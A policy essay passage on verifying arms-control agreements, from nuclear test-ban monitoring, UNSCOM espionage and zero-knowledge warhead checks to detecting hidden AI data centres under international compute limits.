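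Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* presents authentication and signature systems that provably leave no room for a hidden message, and discusses treaty verification as a use for them. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe another safeguard, the Red Box, which monitors nuclear warheads. It signs the data and sends them first to the inspected party, which reviews them before passing them on. Ordinary review would stop an obvious secret from leaving, but it cannot find a message hidden in the choice of r. Engineers who want to monitor AI data centres face the same problem with the centres' outgoing cables.

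### Doubts about the missile story

Simmons gave two accounts of how this work began. In 1985 he traced the underlying problem to systems for verifying a nuclear test ban. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) starts in 1978 with an American plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan needed messages with signatures that the United States could not forge. But the signatures could also reveal a missile's location, because ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

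Klaus Schmeh retold this story on ScienceBlogs in 2018 and reported several doubts about it. In his version, the plan served SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty. One reader objected that SALT II did not require any cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused them with the MX, another American missile. Science for the People's *Launch On Warning* does describe a plan for the MX that was a "shell game" of this sort, with missiles moving between many shelters.

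Schmeh could not work out from Simmons's history how the hidden messages would have worked in the missile system. Simmons wrote it some 20 years after the events, partly from old notes he no longer understood. According to Schmeh, the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice.

These are good reasons to treat the Minuteman story with caution, but they do not affect the mathematics, which the 1985 paper sets out in full. The paper also says that Simmons first thought of the channel as a way to cheat in treaty verification, so the link to arms control does not depend on the later account.

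### What a signature cannot prove

Simmons assumed that the sensor worked and that anyone who wanted to cheat would have to alter its data. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, separates two questions that this assumption combines. The first is whether the data came from the right equipment at the right time and stayed unaltered afterwards, which is all that a signature can verify. The second is whether the equipment gives accurate readings of what is in front of it.

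E can therefore distort what the sensor measures without tampering with the signatures. It could cover a power meter's probe, muffle a test by conducting it in a cavity, or run heavy machinery near the seismometer to drown out weak signals. Extra signatures do not help, because they all authenticate the same reading.

Honest data may also be hard to interpret. One theory predicted that explosions would produce stronger high-frequency signals than earthquakes of similar size. Sandia National Laboratories tested it with a seismometer at Nelson, Nevada, which recorded an explosion and an earthquake about 20 kilometres apart, each about 180 kilometres from the instrument. Contrary to the prediction, only the earthquake stood out from the background above 20 vibrations a second.

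A signature also cannot make the inspected party, E, transmit anything. In the early designs, E handles the data before they reach A, and even if it does not, it supplies the electricity and the cables.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has put some of these ideas into practice, although it is not in force. *A new look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that 44 listed states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. The treaty's International Monitoring System is already running, and includes seismometers and stations that collect radioactive particles from the air. Each country operates the stations on its own territory, and the stations send their data to the treaty organisation (CTBTO) in Vienna. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that member states share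 the data.

One reason to use public-key signatures is that so many states share the data. If members could check the data only with a shared secret key, any of them could also forge it. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. A later Sandia project, *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, signed messages at a particle detector and verified them at a data centre. It also authenticated commands sent to the detector, including one that replaced its key pair and returned only the new public key. Nobody outside the detector then needs to hold the signing key, but everyone has to trust the module that contains it. Simmons's scheme avoids this by letting each party trust its own module.

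*Putting the CTBT into practice* reports that the network authenticates data at the source and that many stations cover overlapping areas, which gives further assurance that nobody has tampered with data to hide an event. Data processing is more centralised. Another Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, warned that the international data centre could be a single point of failure. Signatures would expose false data from the centre, but they could not replace its service if it shut down.

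### The stations that fell silent in 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people and released radioactive material. Two days later the CTBTO said that four of its international stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

That same day, 10 August, the two Russian particle stations nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting. Russian officials reported "communication and network issues" to the CTBTO, according to a Reuters story in The Fiji Times. Two more stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped a few days later, after 13 August according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019).

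Russia had seven such stations in operation, run by its Defence Ministry, which had also carried out the test. On 20 August Lassina Zerbo, the head of the CTBTO, announced that Bilibino and Peleduy were working again and sending their missing data. Peleduy was not among the four, which may be why Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, counted five silent stations.

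Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) raised the question of whether the stations could have failed together by chance. If each of the seven stations were out of action 5% of the time (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, at least four would be out at once about 0.02% of the time. This makes coincidence a poor explanation, but it does not prove tampering, since a fault in a shared communications system could also silence several stations.

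The timing is more suspicious, because in a simulation Zerbo published, the plume from the explosion reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August, just as the stations there stopped sending data. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center in Monterey told DW (Bushuev and Lasica) that Russia apparently did not want others to learn about the release. Russia also said it was not obliged to share radiation data, according to South China Morning Post's *Global network's nuclear sensors in Russia went offline*. A deliberate shutdown seems more likely, at least for those two stations, but the evidence in these reports does not prove it.

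If Russia did switch the stations off, it could not hide the explosion, which other stations had already recorded, but it could withhold evidence about what had exploded. Staff at the Russian Federal Nuclear Centre said that the device might have been a missile with a small reactor or a "nuclear battery", which draws power from radioactive decay. Particles in the air can help to tell these apart. In its log of the evidence, the University of Vienna (2019) at first noted that the authorities had taken none of the usual precautions for a reactor accident. An update on 26 August pointed to a reactor after all, because of reports of isotopes from nuclear fission.

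Late data can still be useful if the station signs each reading together with the time, because a reading that arrives ten days late is then as hard to forge as one that arrives at once. But if the operator switched off the air sampler as well as the transmitter, the station has no readings from that period to send.

Overlapping coverage works for detecting nuclear tests because tremors and particles cross borders, and Russia cannot switch off a station in another country. A power meter inside E's data centre has no such backup. If E disconnects it, the other members know only that the readings have stopped. They cannot treat every gap as a violation, because equipment also fails by accident. They could allow some downtime and send inspectors to any site that exceeded it, but E could deliberately use up the allowance, which at 5% would give it about 18 unmonitored days a year.

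## Inspectors, shared intelligence and the protection of secrets

An inspector who visits state E's data centre to find out why a power meter has stopped may also notice how many chips the building holds, how engineers have connected them and which rooms the army uses. If she passes this on to her own government, E loses secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

The weakest-link claim applies most clearly to secrets like these, because a single dishonest reader can leak a file and each extra reader adds to the risk. By contrast, one honest signer can prevent a forgery, and one honest observer can report a violation. Leaks are also permanent. The members can discard a forged reading once they discover it and search again for a site they missed, but E cannot undo what A's engineers have learned about how E's data centre works.

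### Why a state may refuse inspections it could pass

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem has prevented more agreements than the fear of cheating alone. In its model, one state could secretly build weapons, and another can monitor it and reward it for not doing so. A deal between them has to meet two requirements.

The first is transparency: monitoring must make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state keeps the deal if

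[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one round of the model, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating. G is the value of the weapons to the cheat, and k is the cost of trying to build them. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, τ must be at least 33%. If the weapons are quicker to build, so that λ = 0.15, the minimum rises to 59%.

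The second requirement, security, is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Suppose that in the first example any monitoring with more than a 25% chance of exposing a cheat also reveals where to bomb. Then no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and the two states go without a deal that would have benefited both. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

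The secret a government wants to protect may be a weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. One minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and ministers feared that inspections would show France how little the guarantee was worth. Britain was therefore hiding this weakness from a friendly state as well as from possible enemies.

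The United States similarly changed its mind in the 1980s, when it proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty and then decided that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors could have entered sensitive American factories. Under the much narrower final arrangement, a sensor at a Soviet missile factory showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

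Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure covers the full cost of the races in which they found the trade-off, not just the part that the trade-off caused.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make it hardest to detect violations without exposing secrets. It classifies 24 kinds of weapon by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else the inspectors will learn.

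| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites from about 1970: almost no agreements |

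Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone", and a technology can move into or out of it. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Missiles had left the dead zone by the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union was putting its military missiles in underground silos that satellites could recognise. Space technology moved into it. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s so much military and commercial activity depended on satellites that the United States would not risk letting Soviet inspectors near its own.

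The nuclear case is the most encouraging for a group with a distrusted member. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would send industrial spies to their country as IAEA inspectors, but West Germany still accepted inspections. A nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and the officials saw that inspections would also reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

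Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail, because military and civilian systems look alike and checking them would require access to their inner workings. This objection is weaker against a limit on computing power, because an inspector who only has to establish how much computation a training run used does not need to know whether the resulting model is military or civilian. But inspecting a data centre could still expose other people's secrets.

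### Three inspections or seven

Daley's *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, August 2026) applies both theories to AI computing power. Its historical example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. An inspection could settle whether an ambiguous tremor had been a test, but it could also be used to spy.

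Suppose there are 50 suspicious tremors in a year and one of them is a test. If inspectors choose tremors at random, three inspections have a 6% chance of reaching the test and seven have a 14% chance. If five of the tremors are tests, the chances of reaching at least one are 28% and 55%. Seven inspections are better, but a government still has to judge whether the improvement is worth four more visits by foreign officers. Daley argues that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

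Daley places AI computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Clusters are large and have few suppliers, which helps inspectors, but a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the armed forces. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below the limit could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

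Even a narrow stream of compliance data can reveal a lot. A series of attestations may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. An adversary can combine the attestations with satellite images, hiring patterns and published papers, or store them and analyse them years later with better AI. So although better analysis helps to catch violators, it also makes honest states more reluctant to hand over data.

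Daley proposes a design requirement he calls "filterability". The regime should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He says it is a matter of conjecture whether this can work for AI computing power against a determined state.

### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

Iraq shows what can happen without such a filter. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments supplied its professional staff and much of its equipment, according to an oral history held by the United Nations. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies.

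In January 1999 two American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on Saddam Hussein's security services. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* adds that, according to these reports, the information helped Washington choose targets for its bombing of Iraq in December 1998.

The Clinton administration admitted part of this. It confirmed installing equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the messages about weapons and kept the rest. Officials described the additional intelligence as a by-product and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). They blamed Iraq for the overlap, because the same organisations guarded both the president and the weapons. But a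 White House aide said in TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

In March, Gellman (1999) reported a more serious allegation in the Washington Post, that the United States had also run an eavesdropping operation and hidden it from UNSCOM. The commission had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in them to pick up ordinary Iraqi military communications. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman but neither of the two men who led the commission in those years. American officials had considered the danger that the operation would discredit arms control and decided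 that it was unlikely to be discovered.

Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM when the relays were installed, did not believe the story. He said Iraqi technicians were constantly taking the stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong. Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, but when he asked the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department, none would repeat the government's earlier denial. Former inspectors described another device in the Los Angeles Times' *Spies’ Role Debated in U.N. Inspections of Iraq* (2002). They said American agents planted it in Baghdad in 1998 and sent its intercepts out of the country inside other UN data, which would have made UNSCOM's own communications a covert channel.

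The operation apparently did not stay secret. Gellman's sources said that an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the transmissions and reported them to Tehran, and that Britain intercepted his report and asked the Americans for an explanation, which they did not give.

In the five-state example, the suspect here would be state A, not state E. The United States was a leading inspecting state, and UNSCOM relied on it for aerial photographs, listening equipment and technicians. A regime that vetted only the inspectors from its least popular member would have missed the problem. The member that contributes most to detection may also be the greatest danger to confidentiality, because it has the equipment and skill to misuse its access.

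Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war of 2003 would not have happened. By their account, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the office that handled both Saddam's personal security and the concealment of weapons. Senior American officials concluded that Iraq was still hiding weapons. Saddam's recorded conversations suggest that he feared for his life and his regime, with some reason, since the United States was helping his opponents to plan coups.

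That probably goes too far. Iraq had other reasons to keep inspectors out, since it concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995 and planned to restart its weapons work once sanctions ended. The newspaper revelations did not cause the breakdown of inspections either, because Iraq had already banned them in August 1998. But fear of espionage helps explain why Iraq behaved as if it were hiding weapons when it had none.

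### What UNSCOM's successor changed

The Security Council asked a panel of experts how to restart inspections in Iraq. The panel's chairman, Amorim (1999), reported in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* that some uncertainty is unavoidable and that how much to accept "is a policy judgement". The dispute over three or seven inspections had taught the same lesson. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the panel wanted inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, recounts that the panel also recommended a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence agencies, in which agencies could give inspectors information but should get none back.

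In December 1999 the Council created a new commission, UNMOVIC, by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002) states that its staff, unlike UNSCOM's, were employees of the United Nations. Iraqi oil sales funded the commission, and its chairman had to consult 16 commissioners on his written reports to the Council.

These changes addressed divided loyalties. An inspector on loan expects to return to her own government, which pays her and decides her next job, while a UN employee has less to gain by reporting to her government. But a UN contract cannot stop a determined spy or prevent someone from hiding an antenna in a relay station. To guard against hidden devices, the inspectorate must examine its own equipment or buy it from a supplier other than the state most capable of bugging it.

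### Intelligence that is hard to share

The one-way rule still requires governments to give inspectors their intelligence, which they have reasons to withhold. Suppose a spy tells A where E has built a secret data centre. If A shows the others its evidence, E may identify the spy, and A would lose its source. If A keeps quiet, the others have no reason to act. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this kind of problem a "disclosure dilemma". As Coe and Vaynman summarise it, a state that reveals another's cheating may damage its own ability to detect cheating in future, or weaken other states' incentives to comply. The second danger arises because governments that learn of one violation may expect more and prepare violations of their own.

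Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues for sharing intelligence with inspectorates, while acknowledging that it creates risks for both sides. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret site, but few governments will accept their claims without confirmation. Inspectors have the legitimacy to visit the site and confirm or disprove the suspicion if they are told where to go. Acton considers sharing critical to effective verification and notes that it seems to have become more common, particularly during the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

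A can reduce its own risk by sharing as little as possible, for example by giving the inspectorate a location and a reason to visit but not the name of the spy. If the inspectors find the data centre, their report is the evidence, and nobody has to trust A. This also protects the other members against bad intelligence, such as Curveball's claims about Iraqi biological weapons, because inspectors who followed a false tip would find nothing. A could still send inspectors to places it wants to learn about for other reasons, but the one-way rule removes most of the reward for doing so, provided the inspectors follow it.

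### Limiting what an inspector can learn

The simplest safeguard is to let a state refuse named inspectors, which keeps out people it already suspects. But E could abuse this right by refusing every expert who understands AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state object to an inspector at any time, but the objection does not apply to inspections the state already has notice of. Under that rule, E could still refuse an expert in advance, but could not remove her from a team already on its way.

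The next layer of protection is escorts, who accompany the inspectors, keep them to the agreed route and prevent unauthorised photographs. They cannot control what an inspector notices or remembers, or whom she talks to afterwards. For example, escorts inside the building could not have prevented American team leaders on an early UNSCOM inspection in 1991 from reporting directly to Washington, which, according to Gellman, they did until Ekeus stopped them.

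Managed access goes further by letting the inspected state limit what inspectors can see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and restrict sample analysis to testing for chemicals listed in the treaty. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it kept from inspectors is innocent. Without that duty, E could hide a forbidden machine by claiming it was a trade secret.

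In a data centre, managed access might mean covering the labels on cables while leaving the racks of chips visible for counting. The host would have to decide in advance which details are sensitive, and it may misjudge what a skilled observer can infer from what is left visible.

After the visit, the inspectorate can divide its files into compartments, so that each analyst sees only what her task requires. This reduces the damage from a leak but not the number of leaks. Suppose ten analysts each have a 2% chance of leaking in a year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one leak is 18% whether or not the files are divided, but if each analyst reads a different tenth, a single leak exposes only that tenth instead of everything. Compartments also make it harder to notice a pattern that runs across several files, and someone eventually has to combine the results.

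### Devices that show only the answer

All these safeguards still either let a person see something sensitive or depend on her not looking. An information barrier removes the person from the measurement. A detector measures the secret object inside a closed case, a processor compares the result with an agreed criterion, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. For a nuclear warhead, the criterion might be whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium. The full measurement would reveal details of the design, so the device must never display or leak it.

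The inspecting party needs *authentication* of such a device, meaning assurance that it is the agreed one, works correctly and has not been altered to show green for an empty box. The host needs *certification*, meaning assurance that the device is safe to use near the warhead and has no hidden transmitter or memory that would carry the measurement away. Each side would like to be the last to handle the device before the measurement, because neither can trust it after the other has had it overnight.

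One solution is to design the device jointly, build many copies and let chance decide which of them to use. Suppose the two sides build 20 and the host secretly alters two. The inspectors pick ten at random, take them away and open them. The first altered device escapes with a chance of 10 in 20, and if it does, the second escapes with a chance of 9 in 19. The inspectors therefore find at least one with a probability of

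1 − (10/20 × 9/19) = 76%

To cheat successfully, the host needs the inspectors to miss both altered devices, which has a 24% chance, and then to choose one of them for the measurement. The inspectors choose from the remaining ten devices, so if both altered devices are still among them, the chance of picking one is 2 in 10. The host's overall chance of success is therefore about 5%. Altering only one device gives the same 5%, and opening more devices would not lower it. Building more devices would lower it, to 1% with 100 copies and a single altered one.

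The host can use the same method to look for hidden transmitters, by opening its own random sample of devices before any device goes near a warhead. A used device has to stay with the host because its memory may contain secrets, so the inspectors can take home only devices that never measured anything.

The calculation assumes that anyone who opens an altered device will recognise the alteration. That is reasonable for an extra antenna, but much less so for a change inside a microchip. If both sides buy the same chip from a supplier that neither can check, all 20 devices could have the same flaw, and choosing among them at random would not help.

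### Taking part without learning the secret

Britain and Norway started working on these problems together in 2007. The partnership was unusual because Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire them. British scientists therefore could not show the Norwegians a warhead. The two countries developed an information barrier that uses gamma rays to check for weapons plutonium. They also swapped roles in a rehearsal inspection in Norway in 2009. Norway played a nuclear-armed host, Britain played an inspecting state without nuclear weapons, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. Each side had to deal with the other's usual concerns, and neither revealed a real weapon design.

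In 2017 Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States held a larger exercise, LETTERPRESS, in Britain. Norway and Sweden took part in verifying simulated nuclear disarmament without receiving any weapons secrets.

This matters for a group that does not fully trust all its members, because if inspectors never receive the secret, adding a country to the team need not increase the risk of a leak. States A and E could then help inspect each other's sites. However, the partners in these exercises were friendly and used mock weapons. They tested whether the procedures are workable, which is an easier test to pass than withstanding a host that has spent years planning to cheat.

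### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier still briefly records the secret inside its case, so the secret is safe only if the electronics keep it there. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detector never records the secret. It is based on the *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

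The inspectors first need a template, a warhead they believe is real, for instance one they picked at random from a deployed missile. The aim is to show that another object, which the host wants to dismantle and have counted as a warhead, is identical to the template.

If neutrons pass through a warhead onto a grid of detectors, the pattern of counts reveals the design. The host therefore loads each detector in advance with a secret starting count, chosen so that the starting and expected counts add up to the same total in every detector. Suppose one detector should receive 300 neutrons and another 650. The host sets them to 700 and 350, so that after the test both show about 1,000. For a genuine warhead, every detector shows about the same number, and the inspectors learn only that the object matched. The starting counts also need the right amount of random variation, because otherwise small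 fluctuations in the totals could reveal the pattern.

A dishonest host could present a fake and choose starting counts that suit it. The host therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors before it knows which set the inspectors will use on the template and which on the other object. If one set suits the fake and the other suits the template, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors will swap them, which would make the results look wrong. After five rounds with fresh detectors and fresh choices, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

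The method assumes that the template is genuine, that nobody can change the starting counts after the inspectors choose, and that the inspectors have not smuggled in their own detector. It protects the secret only if the host presents the object it promised, since a mismatch reveals something about how that object differs from the template. In 2016 researchers demonstrated the principle on arrangements of metal cubes, which differ greatly from a warhead in a military store.

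### Sealed records for every warhead

A different approach protects the records instead of the objects. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system that lets the United States and Russia track each other's warheads without learning where they are. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of records with a new entry whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles it. The owner keeps the entries secret but sends the other country data about each one.

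The first is a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner combines each field of the entry, such as the time or the location, with a random value and computes a digital fingerprint of the result. The other country cannot read the entry from the fingerprint, but if the owner later changes the entry, the fingerprint will no longer match. The fingerprints form a tree, so the owner can open one field and keep the others sealed. The second is a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted length of time.

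At agreed intervals, each country chooses some of the other's sealed entries and asks to see particular fields. In Perry's example, a Russian train has 72 to 80 hours to deliver a warhead but loses a day in a blizzard. Russia cannot produce the usual proof, so it marks the entry as an exception and explains the delay. The United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission.

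Neither country trusts the other's standard method for computing fingerprints, because its designers might have built in a hidden weakness. The system therefore uses both methods and joins the results:

H(x) = H_US(x) || H_RU(x)

Adding a second participant's method makes forgery harder but leaks easier. To replace an entry with a false one that has the same fingerprints, a cheat would have to defeat both methods, so one sound method is enough to protect the integrity of the records. But the other country receives both fingerprints, so if either method has a flaw that lets its designers recover what went in, they can read the entry however good the other method is.

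The system also depends on a trusted setup, in which the two countries generate the public values used to make and check the proofs. Anyone who kept the secret numbers used to generate those values could forge proofs of false statements. The countries can guard against this by generating the values jointly, so that a forger would need the secret contributions of both.

The larger assumption is that the national databases are accurate. A country could seal a false entry as securely as a true one. Perry argues that governments have strong reasons to keep good records, since an error could lead to the loss or theft of a warhead, and that rival intelligence agencies might notice a fake set of records. Deception is therefore risky but still possible, so inspectors would need to compare some records with actual warheads.

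The tests so far have involved only the American side. Perry's team published the code and showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The team based its rules for both countries on discussions with recently retired American officials, so Russian custodians have yet to say whether the rules fit the way they work.

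## States that are harder to inspect, and computing power hidden in them

Sealed records do not help with a weapon that its owner never recorded. The INF Treaty had this problem despite its thorough inspections. The treaty required the Soviet Union to declare and destroy its SS-23 missiles, but the Soviet Union had given 72 of them to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany two years before signing (Arms Control Association, *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s*, 1997). None of these countries was a party to the treaty, and inspectors visited only sites the two parties had declared.

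The United States learned of the hidden SS-23 missiles in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1990) pointed out that, days before the announcement, the Bush administration had told Congress that the treaty was meeting its goal under strict verification. Congressman Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, blamed poor intelligence. American agencies knew so little about SS-23 production that the United States had accepted the Soviet total of 239 missiles, and the hidden missiles added another 30% to that figure.

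The Soviet government replied that it had given the missiles to countries the treaty did not bind, and had done so before the treaty existed. Paula DeSutter, who headed the US State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, explains in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) that the legal question was whether the Soviet Union still "possessed" the missiles. American officials found that each missile had a part for attaching a nuclear warhead, and in September 1991 they concluded that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty.

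A haven is a territory where weak checks let a violation go unseen, and the violator may be someone other than the territory's own government. In the five-state example, suppose that C keeps poor records of the chips its companies import. State A or state E could set up a secret data centre there through a local firm, and C's government might never know. Every member therefore has to accept inspection as a possible host, even if the others trust its intentions.

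### When a hidden data centre matters

The 72 missiles probably made little military difference compared with the 957 shorter-range missiles that the Soviet Union had destroyed. A hidden data centre would make a difference only if it could finish a forbidden training run before the other members found and stopped it. The time it needs is the amount of computation in the run divided by the combined useful speed of the site's chips.

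Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate this for a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. They count chips in H100-equivalents, each with the capacity of one Nvidia H100, and assume each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. The table extends their calculation to higher limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from other proposals.

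| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations (MIRI's limit) | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

Suppose the other members have a 5% chance each month of discovering a site with 10,000 chips. They have an 86% chance of finding it before it reaches a limit of 10^27 operations, but a 2% chance if the limit is 10^25. They might also have noticed its construction. Finding the site afterwards may be too late, because the owner can copy the finished model and move it elsewhere.

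A high limit makes small havens harmless, but the limit may have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over six years to keep covering the same capability. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would then need 12 days to reach the limit, instead of 32 years. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient algorithms, though this restriction is harder to verify than a count of chips.

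### Equal rules and unequal trust

It seems sensible to do more inspections in territories that are harder to inspect. In The Foreign Service Journal, DeSutter wrote that the United States would ordinarily demand far less verification from Britain than from North Korea. She regretted that there tends to be pressure for uniform terms in multilateral talks. She also warned against "feel-good verification", meaning inspections that have almost no chance of catching anyone but persuade the public that the problem has gone away. Terms mild enough for every government to accept could easily lead to verification of this kind.

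The IAEA has faced this conflict for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. Until the 1990s, however, inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites.

IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA learned how far the work had gone only after the 1991 Gulf War.

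In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a remedy, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must also declare things like uranium mines, research on nuclear fuel and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to check for traces of undeclared work. According to Scher and colleagues, 144 states allowed these visits in June 2025. But the protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it.

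The IAEA also began planning inspections around each state as a whole, a method it calls the state-level approach. Its analysts work out how a country could obtain material for a bomb, and inspectors focus on the most plausible routes. A country with an enrichment plant gets a different plan from one that only runs reactors. If the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared work in a country that accepts the Additional Protocol, it can reduce routine visits there.

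Russia and several other governments objected to this approach in the early 2010s. They argued that states with the same legal obligations should carry the same burden, and that IAEA officials might let politics or a rival's intelligence decide whom to inspect. The IAEA replied that it applies one method to every state and uses technical factors, such as a country's nuclear facilities and the inspectors' experience there. The objection still has some force, because one factor is how well a state cooperates, which leaves room for judgement.

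Suppose the five states can carry out 20 surprise inspections a year, and that E has 60 buildings that could hold a secret data centre while each of the others has 10. If every state gets four inspections, a hidden site in A has a 40% chance of being visited but one in E has a 7% chance, which makes E the safest place to hide one. If inspectors instead choose 20 of the 100 buildings at random, the chance is 20% everywhere. E would have no good reason to call random selection discriminatory, since it does not depend on anyone's opinion of E.

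MIRI's draft varies the checks by data centre instead of by country. A site that could easily train a large model would get closer monitoring, while a site with military secrets might allow fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues admit that other members may find this unfair. It is also risky, because a military site with few foreign inspectors is an obvious place for a government to hide a training run.

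### Following chips and searching for hidden ones

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI chips into three tasks: keeping new chips from escaping the system, finding existing undeclared chips, and preventing forbidden uses of monitored chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limit falls, because smaller sites leave fewer traces. Existing proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on the other two tasks.

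| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Can the host state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
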